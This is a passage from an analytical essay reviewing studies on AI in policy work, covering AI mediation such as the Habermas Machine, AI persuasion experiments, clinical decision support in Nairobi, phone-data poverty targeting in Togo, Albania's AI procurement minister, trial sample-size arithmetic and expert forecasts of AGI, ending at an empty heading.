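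Creative strength was the only measure without a significant difference, with AI averaging 7.6 out of 10 and the students 5.0 (p = 0.064). Byrge and colleagues suggest that this could indicate a weakness of language models, but a test with only three AI entries can easily miss a real difference, and another of their analyses of the same scores gave a p-value of 0.011. The bigger limitation is that the study compared AI with schoolchildren.

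### Experts as the competition

Later studies have compared AI with stronger opponents. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) comes closest to the blind comparison of policy plans that the benchmarks lack. Experts ranked recommendations by human researchers, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on Chinese social security. DeepSeek-R1 came first in nine of ten cases, and the human researchers came first in the other, which concerned family support for disabled elderly people.

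The models had written bullet points and the researchers had written paragraphs, so the experts could have told who wrote what. To prevent this, the study condensed the researchers' paragraphs into bullet points, but this may also have cut their reasons and conditions. For example, "Give the flats to families first" is a weaker recommendation without the sentences explaining what will happen to everyone else. The study made only ten comparisons, all in one field, and edited only one side's work, so a larger study is worth running. The results are still some evidence that experts can prefer AI's policy advice to that of people who know the subject.

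Research proposals are further from city policy, but writing one also involves defining a question, choosing a method and stating what is achievable in the time. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave AI-written and expert-written proposals almost the same average score, about 3.5. The AI reviewers disagreed with the human reviewers. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, gave the AI-written proposals 4.47 and the human-written ones 3.59.

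All the reviewers gave the AI proposals their lowest marks for feasibility, timeline and awareness of risk. The plans tended to be over-ambitious, with timelines in suspiciously round numbers. A housing plan with that fault might have 200 flats opening in exactly twelve months, regardless of how long planning approval and construction would take. But AI and human proposals also scored closest on feasibility, so the experts may not have been much better at it.

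*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared 36 research proposals, each written by one person working with AI, with 34 written by pairs of people. Human judges gave a high score, an average of at least 4, to six proposals from each set. GPT-4.1 gave high scores to 15 of the AI-assisted proposals and 8 of the others. A council that relied on an AI judge would conclude that AI had improved its staff's work, even though the people reading that work saw no overall improvement. AI could still be the better choice in practice without improving the proposals, since a chatbot costs less than a second planner.

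### Seeing a different problem

In all these studies, someone else had set the topic. But the city's staff first have to decide whether they are dealing with a shortage of homes, untreated illness or something nobody has named yet. Sabbah and Li (2025), in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, divide this work into discovering possible problems, which calls for a wide search, and then defining one precisely enough to act on.

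People are often poor at the first step, framing the problem. They settle for an adequate explanation, look for evidence that supports it and hurry on to solutions. Sabbah and Li argue that a language model could offer framings that a team would not have considered. It could also introduce biases and invented facts, and the team might rely on it too much. Their paper is conceptual, so these are hypotheses rather than findings.

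The hopes and the worries could both be right, because a chatbot could broaden each person's view while narrowing the group's. Suppose ten members of a council's staff each name three causes of homelessness, for a total of 15 different causes. Each then consults the same chatbot and comes back with six causes, but the lists overlap so much that they contain only eight different ones. The circular-economy contest gives some reason to expect this, because the texts of people's ideas differed from one another more than those of GPT-4's ideas did. The improvement from a better prompt suggests that the council could reduce the problem, for instance by giving each department a different starting point.

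The student contest required entrants to choose an underlying problem, but the evaluators did not mark that choice separately. In a direct test, researchers would give staff the same case files, with or without AI, and ask them to explain the problem before anyone mentioned solutions. The researchers would then count the distinct explanations across the whole group. They could also ask the nurse, the shop owner and the man in the tent whether their own view of the problem was on the list.

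### How the Habermas Machine works

A new framing may give the residents something better to disagree about, but they still have to reach agreement. The best-known attempt to help them is an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. It takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, set out the procedure. With a question such as "Should the city open a shelter in the centre?", it would run as follows:

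1. Five residents each take five minutes to write down their opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts many candidate "group statements" that try to express what the five have in common.
3. A second model predicts, from each resident's opinion, how that resident would rank the candidates. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the leading statements.
4. The residents rank those statements themselves, and the same rule selects a winner.
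5. Each resident writes a private critique of the winner.
6. The machine uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements, and the residents rank these too.
7. The residents choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The whole round takes about 15 minutes. The voting rule has to handle candidate statements that are nearly identical. Suppose three residents want flats with a visiting nurse and two want a shelter. If two versions of the flats statement split the three first choices two to one, the shelter statement ties for the lead. A rule that compares statements in pairs avoids this, because either version of the flats statement beats the shelter statement by three votes to two. Arrow's theorem still applies to such a rule, but the machine can get around it by writing a new option after reading the critiques, which isn't possible with a fixed ballot.

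### What it achieved

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements their group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

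The machine did modestly better than amateur mediators. The human mediators also had no critique round, and a professional would normally ask questions and go back to people with new offers. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after a correction for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

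The critiques helped, as participants chose the revised statement over the original about two-thirds of the time. In a further experiment, participants ranked revisions that used their critiques above revisions that ignored them, which ruled out the possibility that they merely preferred whichever statement came last.

Tessler and colleagues also measured whether groups became less divided. Their index is the gap between the share of a group that agrees with a position and the share that disagrees:

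group agreement = | % who agree − % who disagree |

A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 on the index, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The index rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises its score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to this happening in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. When people only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, the index did not change.

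The comparison with reading alone shows that mediation had an effect, but not that the mediator had to be an AI. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged by a similar amount in the rounds where they had preferred the human mediator's statement, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the private, shuttle-style procedure may explain the effect.

A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, produced similar results over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, for example, while views on Brexit did not change. Opinions shifted in a consistent direction on about five of the nine questions. The assembly heard no expert witnesses and made no decisions.

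### Critics and later tests

Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may work against deliberation, and that Habermas did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of target, training data and voting rule reflects a view of what deliberation is for. The designers reply that a statement can record a "settled disagreement", which people endorse because it describes their differences fairly. Such a statement would be an achievement in the city, but the council would still have to decide where to put the flats.

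Others worry that the machine may neglect minorities. Its revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, although minorities made up only 29% of the participants. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that this holds only on average. The machine could give a minority, such as tenants, too much weight in one group and none in the next, and the minority's average weight could still exceed its share of participants. The paper argues for voting rules that guarantee a minority's influence in every deliberation.

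A council that pastes a thousand comments into an ordinary chatbot may get worse results than the Habermas Machine's. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues, who found that language models' summaries under-represent minority views and change with the order of the contributions. A plain summary also lacks the predicted election, which contributed most to making the Habermas Machine's statements acceptable. But the predicted election creates a risk, because the machine infers people's preferences instead of asking for them, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes. Residents can correct a bad ranking of the statements they are shown, but they can't correct a prediction that eliminated a statement before they saw it.

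The participants also never meet. This protects a tenant who would be afraid to contradict her landlord, but it gives people little chance to build trust. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) concedes that without such relationships, the implementation of a policy may suffer even if people support it in principle. Some residents may not take part at all, and an agreement among the others would not bind them. In a study of 1,850 Germans, described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They judged the idea without seeing any output, so experience might change their minds.

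The most informative later experiment put an AI facilitator into live group discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide a budget among charities after five minutes of online chat. The groups' decisions determined how $7,200 of real money was split, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the split. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups tried two styles of AI facilitator and also talked without one.

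Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, because these strangers had been promised more influence if they agreed and already scored around 90 out of 100. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made everyone feel included, but the transcripts showed that they shared the conversation no more equally than before.

The facilitators also changed how participants divided the money. With one of them, participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than without a facilitator. Parisi and colleagues think this happened because the AI kept restating the splits that people had proposed, which made unusual ones look more legitimate. They classed this analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the city's 400 flats were subject to the same shift, residents would probably still report that the discussion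 had gone well, but 22 flats would go to different people.

Parisi and colleagues did not include a human facilitator, who might have steered the groups just as much. Their result is not a failed replication of the Habermas Machine, because the tasks were very different. Their result does show that people's satisfaction with an AI mediator is poor evidence that it helped them agree.

### Persuading people

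The evidence that AI can beat experts is much stronger for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table gives the effects in points on this scale, relative to a chat about an unrelated topic.

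| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching tool showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual persuader was reliably better than the AI.

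Speed and length explain much of the AI's lead. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The AI's lead would therefore be less certain at a public meeting, where it would have to argue at the pace of speech.

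In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effects then faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the donors received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

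### Scoring the persuasion prediction

AI clearly beat champions who had money, preparation and coaching. For opinions discussed by text, this makes it hard to maintain the reasoning behind Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, which was that people were already close to the limit.

These experiments do not refute the prediction, because it concerns persuading people to act against their own interest, and none of the experiments required anyone to do that. Someone who gives 50 pence to a children's charity may be doing what they want with it, and a donor who later regretted the gift would have lost little. The debaters and canvassers also talked to people one at a time, without automated tools, whereas the prediction concerns trained teams that may use such tools.

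A better test could give each participant £50 and a choice between two options, one of which plainly pays less and benefits nobody else. Either an AI or a trained team would try to persuade them to choose the worse option. If AI succeeded much more often than the team, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. Researchers would have to repay participants' losses afterwards without telling them in advance, so an ethics board might reasonably refuse. A failure by AI would also be informative only if the team sometimes succeeded, since AI cannot do worse than a team that never succeeds.

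### Agreement is something else

A persuader tries to win support for a fixed plan. If the council instructed an AI to win support for a shelter, the AI would succeed by getting the shop owner to support it more, and nothing he said could change the plan. A mediator lets the plan change as well. The shop owner might accept the shelter if its entrance faced another street and the council paid for a night warden, and the final terms would then include something he had asked for.

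If support for the shelter rises from 45% to 58% in a survey, the council can't tell from the figure whether residents were worn down by 37 claims each or obtained better terms. The difference will matter when building work begins. The shelter will stand for decades and needs more lasting support than a 13-point gain that shrinks to 2 points within a year, whereas a signed commitment to pay for a warden would still be in force.

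AI can also improve a disagreement without changing anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested rewordings, which the person could accept, edit or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views in public, but their policy positions stayed the same. The measure that Hackenburg and colleagues used would therefore show no effect. The assistant might still be more useful than a persuasive AI to the nurse and the shop owner, who will go on disagreeing about the same street for years.

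### An experiment with something to lose

None of these studies required participants to live with what they had agreed. The Habermas Machine's groups endorsed statements, and the researchers surveyed their positions only immediately before and after the sessions, so it is unknown how long the convergence lasted. The charity groups spent real money, but it was not their own, and the benefits went to other people. A resident who supports a hypothetical shelter may still hire a lawyer to oppose a real one.

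A test with real stakes would need a public body to promise to carry out whatever a group agreed, within the law and a fixed budget. Researchers could assign groups by lottery to an AI mediator, a professional mediator or a professional using the AI, with equal time and the same chance to revise. The people most affected would have to take part, including those who sleep outside. Six months after everyone had learned how the mediator worked, the researchers would ask whether residents still accepted the terms and had kept them.

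Such a trial would be large because each group counts as a single result. If professionals secured a lasting agreement in 50% of groups and the AI in 65%, the researchers would need about 170 groups for each kind of mediator, or 510 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One city cannot divide its housing programme among that many groups, but many towns together could let neighbourhoods decide on smaller things, such as how to spend $10,000 on a street where people sleep outside. The grants would total about $5 million.

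The rules would also have to let a group finish without an agreement. Residents may fully understand a proposal and still refuse it, and a mediator scored only on signatures would have a reason to keep pressing them.

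## Use in government and public services

Governments and clinics have already used AI in work that affected people's lives. How much the city council can learn from such a case depends on what was left to the AI. If an AI chose who got the 400 flats and staff simply carried out its choice, the AI would be deciding. If it suggested names to caseworkers who could ignore them, it would be advising. It might also do one tame part of the work, such as estimating which of the 900 applicants have the lowest incomes, once the council had chosen income as the criterion.

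### Advice for small firms in Kenya

Running a small firm is open-ended in some of the ways that running a housing programme is. The owner has no full list of options and can't be sure which change caused a good month. But most owners want higher profits, so there is no dispute like the one between the shop owner and the nurse.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that began in 2023 with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, whose businesses included poultry farms and fast-food restaurants. Some were randomly chosen to receive a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4, which answered each question with three to five suggestions. The others received a standard business guide. The researchers surveyed everyone four times over the next two months and combined revenue and profits into one index.

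On average, the AI's advice made no detectable difference. The estimate was +0.05 or −0.01 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers treated extreme values. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose firms had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those whose firms had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

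Weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. In an exploratory analysis, the weaker owners were especially likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more. The stronger owners chose changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. Similarly, a housing department that knows its landlords might benefit from an AI, while a weaker department using the same AI might end up running a useless publicity campaign.

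GPT-4 is now very old, and a newer model might find out more about a firm before advising it. The experiment also doesn't show how AI compares with a human consultant. The guide was a weak comparison, because only one of the 640 owners mentioned it when they described what they had changed.

### Advice in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI advice on a larger scale. Clinical officers, who train for three or four years and are not doctors, treat most of its patients. As they type their notes, a tool called AI Consult sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must read a red warning but can then ignore it.

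*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without an AI tool, 39,849 in total. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinical officers had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

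*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that gave the tool to 52 clinical officers and withheld it from 51. Together, they saw 9,691 enrolled patients from April to July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and dying. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of those in the other group.

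The two groups of officers saw patients at different mixes of clinics, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer. They estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. The trial therefore can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

Expert reviewers still thought the care was better. In the 2,000 visits they examined, the odds that they rated the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. AI improved the reviewers' ratings without a detectable improvement in outcomes, which is a reason for caution about any housing plan that is judged better on paper.

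The better diagnoses may still have helped patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Death or hospital admission was rarer, at 0.4% without the tool and 0.3% with it. If those were the true rates, a trial would need about 55,000 patients in each group to detect the difference. That fits the researchers' estimate that detecting modest effects on rare events would require more than 100,000 patients in total.

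A few rare cases could also account for much of the tool's value. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a sign of a heart defect in an infant and credited AI Consult. She said that on any other day the child "would have just gone home". One such case matters a great deal to the family but barely changes a total of about 100 failures in each group.

The trial compared officers with AI to officers without it, so it doesn't show what the AI would have achieved alone. The officers may have wasted some good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%, and the experts thought their response was justified only 28% of the time. But an AI working alone could not have done physical examinations, such as listening to the infant's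 chest.

### Finding the poorest people in Togo

In 2020, Togo used machine learning for one tame part of a poverty programme. The government was sending cash by mobile phone to people hurt by the pandemic, but it had no register of household incomes. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the research team helped extend the programme to rural areas. The team used satellite images to find the poorest districts. They then surveyed a sample of phone subscribers, trained a model to predict poverty from patterns of phone use, and applied it to everyone else with a phone.

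The programme had enough money for 29% of the people in the 100 poorest districts. If the aim was to reach the poorest, the cash should have gone to the poorest 290 of every 1,000 people there. The phone model would have reached about 136 of them, compared with about 113 if the programme had paid everyone in the poorest larger regions, but it would still have missed more than half. In a simulation of a national programme, a full and recent register of households would have done better than the phone model. When the model or its data were about 18 months out of date, the model lost almost all of its accuracy advantage over choosing by region.

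The programme's original rule, which favoured informal workers, was the worst at reaching the poorest. In the rural districts it would have missed 78% of them, while picking names at random would have missed about 70%. But the government had chosen that rule to help people whom the lockdown had forced to stop working, who were often not the poorest. Someone who thought lost wages deserved more help than long-standing poverty could accept all the study's figures and still prefer the original rule.

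People had to settle that question before they could judge whether the model was right about anyone. The council would have to do the same before using a similar model to rank its 900 applicants. The Togo comparison also measured who would get the money, not how it affected them.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closest to announcing that an AI would make government decisions. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public tenders. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) reports that Diella was to manage and award all public contracts and make the process "100% free of corruption". But Rama has also said that Diella "will not operate completely independently" and that anyone with an interest could audit each step, according to the Media and Information Agency's *30th Anniversary of Public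 Procurement in Albania Marks Reflection on Achievements*. This sounds more like a system that prepares decisions under supervision than one that makes them itself.

Accounts conflict on what Diella currently does. *Ministryně bez těla a bez emocí*, a 2026 article in the Czech magazine Respekt, says it already assesses tenders. But in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated announcement from the government's Media and Information Agency, the economy minister gives autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has promised a second assistant, Gjoni.

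Announcements are much easier to find than results. Respekt notes that Diella's makers have faced accusations of corruption, and Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the project a smokescreen for embezzlement. These are allegations, and even if true, they would not show how well the software judges bids.

A fair test would randomly assign similar contracts to Diella or to the usual officials, then compare prices, the number of bidders and what auditors found later. It might still miss corruption that had moved to an earlier stage. An official could write the specification for a new shelter so that only a cousin's company qualified, and even an AI that couldn't be bribed would then award that company the contract. Picking the best bid under published criteria is a fairly tame task compared with deciding what the country should buy.

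### More activity without more results

Without a trial, an agency may judge its AI by how much work gets done, which can be misleading, as software development shows. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, recorded 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases (finished versions that other people can use).

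Measurable gains for users were even smaller. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. Because developers chose whether to adopt the tools, this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The study also omits software that companies write for their own use.

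The pattern fits a model in which AI and human work complement each other, so that a shortage of one limits the value of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. If the two count equally and both start at 1, the model gives:

output = (½ × AI part⁻³ + ½ × human part⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the AI part grows to 2.8, as the code changes did, and the human part stays the same, output rises by 24%. If the AI part were unlimited, output would rise by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption.

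New companies show a similar gap. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that generative AI has drawn in more founders without a proportional rise in high-quality, growing ventures. In the city, AI might help caseworkers complete three times as many housing applications. If there are still only 400 flats, the main effect will be a longer queue, even though it would look like a success to anyone counting applications.

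### Why trials of outcomes are scarce

The council really wants to know whether following an AI's plan leaves fewer people on the streets than following its planners' own. One city can't answer this, because its street count also depends on rents, the weather and who does the counting. Suppose the yearly change in the count varies between cities with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the AI's plans would improve it by 5 points. For the usual 80% chance of detecting the benefit and 5% risk of a false alarm:

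cities per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ benefit)²
= 2 × 7.84 × (20 ÷ 5)² ≈ 251

Detecting a 5-point benefit would require about 500 cities to let a lottery decide whose plan they followed. Detecting a 10-point benefit would take only 126 cities, but a 5-point benefit would still be well worth having, because it would mean 50 fewer people outside in a city that has 1,000.

A small trial is likely to miss the benefit or exaggerate it. With 30 cities in each group, it would have only a 16% chance of detecting the 5-point benefit. The measured benefit would have to be at least 10 points, twice the real one, to be statistically significant. If researchers published only their successes, councils relying on the published trials would get at most half the benefit they expected.

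Models can also become outdated before a trial's results are published. Agweyu and colleagues finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and published in June 2026, by which time much stronger models than GPT-4o were available. By the end of a three-year housing trial, probably no council would still choose the model it tested.

### Cheaper designs

With better forecasts, researchers would need fewer cities. If they could use rents and past trends to predict half the variation in street counts, and adjusted for this in the analysis, they would need about 125 cities in each group instead of 251.

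They could also randomise smaller units, such as caseworkers, as the Nairobi trial did with clinical officers. Suppose 20% of a caseworker's clients normally return to the street within a year, and AI advice would cut that to 15%. Clients of the same caseworker tend to have similar results, so each adds less information than an independent person would. If the trial needs 1.5 times as many people to make up for this, as Agweyu and colleagues assumed for theirs, about 1,350 clients in each group would be enough to detect that difference. If each caseworker has 40 clients, each group needs 34 caseworkers, and one large city might have enough for both groups.

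A trial that gives AI to only some caseworkers tests advice about individual clients, not the council's programme. It can also show a benefit that doesn't exist for the city as a whole. If the caseworkers with AI submit better applications, their clients may get flats that would otherwise have gone to other caseworkers' clients. The AI group would then do better than the other group, but the same number of people would be sleeping outside. Randomising neighbourhoods has a similar weakness, because people can walk from one to another.

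Another option is to introduce the AI in every city but in random order, with perhaps 20 cities starting every six months. Researchers compare each city with its own past and with the cities still waiting. Mayors may agree to this more readily, since no city misses out. But the comparison group shrinks and finally disappears. If a shelter takes two years to open, most of the waiting cities will have started before the first results arrive. The later cities will also be using newer models, so the trial measures a mixture of systems.

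The quickest option is to use an early sign such as missed rent, provided that it predicts the outcome that matters. The better diagnoses in Nairobi show how uncertain that can be, and the evidence from Togo is a clearer warning. Researchers there tested the cash payments themselves in a randomised trial of 49,083 people, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* reports that in surveys, people who received the money had better food security and mental health. Machine-learning estimates from phone data did not show similar gains, even though related methods had predicted quite well who was poor.

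Phone records may distinguish a trader from a farm labourer without showing that the labourer's family ate better this month. Similarly, missed rent might identify the tenants most at risk of losing their flats but fail to show that a visiting nurse has helped them. Before relying on missed rent to judge a housing programme, researchers could check whether completed programmes that reduced it in the first year also had fewer tenants homeless again by the third.

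## Forecasts about AI, and how they are checked

Few trials measure outcomes, so people who want to know whether AI will surpass humans at wicked problems often turn to forecasts about AI. The best-known forecasts are about professional tasks, mathematics and programming, and their dates range from the next few years to the next century. How relevant they are to a wicked problem like homelessness depends on what each forecaster predicted and who will decide whether it came true.

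### What experts expect

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, whom the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

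In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. People often quote these dates without that condition. The experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and about 60% by 2065.

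This definition covers city planning because it is a mainly non-physical occupation. But if a planner's job consisted of 20 tasks, an AI could be worse than the planner at two of them and still count as AGI. If those two were bringing residents to an agreement and deciding which view of the problem to act on, AGI could arrive before AI had surpassed anybody at the wicked part of the job. AI experts would also be the ones voting on whether AGI had arrived, and they may know little about housing.

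AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks about two milestones. The first is AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, the researchers put a 50% chance on the first by 2047 and on the second by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. Either the researchers think there is more to a job than its tasks, or small changes in wording move their answers by decades. Later results can't establish which date was better, because AI Impacts collects opinions but appoints nobody to decide whether they were right.

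The instructions also leave out part of what makes a problem wicked. AI Impacts told respondents to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it. A jury's authority comes partly from its members being fellow citizens, and the council's authority over the 400 flats comes partly from residents having elected it. Respondents who followed the instructions would therefore have set aside the standing to decide, which Levine thinks AI lacks.

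The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition is hard to check because no company is likely to face that choice, so somebody would have to judge what the company would have done. Members of the group moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier in 2026.

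The 18 questions in the expert panel's first three rounds covered subjects such as self-driving taxis, electricity use, drug sales and AI companions. None was about whether AI would make better policy or handle a social problem. The closest they came to strategy was a description of rapid progress in which AI agents run a publishing company and a film studio like "highly competent CEOs".

The spring 2026 survey came somewhat closer. The institute asked whether AI would make people in the United States better or worse at several things over the next 20 years. About 73% of experts thought people would get better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. On making difficult decisions, 58% of experts expected improvement, while the public was split, with 37% expecting people to get better and 39% expecting them to get worse. These answers are about people who have AI, so they aren't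 forecasts of whether AI would do better than those people. Most experts (68%) also expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships. If they are right, the shop owner and the nurse could each become better at solving problems and still find it harder to agree.

### Narrow questions and vague ones

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have a standing reason to avoid the questions that matter most. A forecasting question needs an outcome that nobody can dispute, so they think forecasters choose narrow skills such as exam performance. Their example is a Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity", which Metaculus defined by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, though the name suggests AI that is as good as people at everything. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040. Narayanan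 and Kapoor don't find that surprising, and they think it reveals very little about AI's effects on the world.

The usual reply is that nobody can score a vague question. Narayanan is himself one of the researchers behind the expert panel, which includes such a question. Experts forecast how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale from a leading brand of windscreen wipers to the rise of humans. Murphy and colleagues wrote that they would never resolve the question because it is "inherently subjective". In 2026 the experts put 35% on an impact like that of electricity and another 35% on something bigger. Those figures describe what the experts believe, but nobody will score them for accuracy in 2040.

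As a compromise, the institute has asked forecasters to predict a later vote. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. A vote produces a definite number, so the institute can score the forecasts even if people still disagree about what happened.

The compromise caused confusion. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance that progress would be rapid. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal, pointed out that the share of the panel an expert expects to vote for rapid progress can differ from the probability she gives it. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. She should then predict a share of 0.23 × 90%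 + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The institute corrected its report, but at least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question, and nobody knows how many others did.

The institute defended its design by saying that people in 2030 may disagree about which description came true. titotal suggested asking both questions, one about what experts believe and one that someone can score. That seems right, and it would take the panel only a few more minutes.

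A panel vote would work less well for homelessness because the result would depend partly on the panelists' values, as it does when judges compare housing plans. Forecasters would therefore also be predicting who sat on the panel.

Forecasters can also make a vague idea checkable by asking whether somebody will claim it has happened. The Metaculus question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI* resolved to "No", which anyone could verify by reading the news. But such a claim may be false, as it would be if a mayor announced that AI had ended homelessness while people were still sleeping on the street.

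### How earlier forecasts fared

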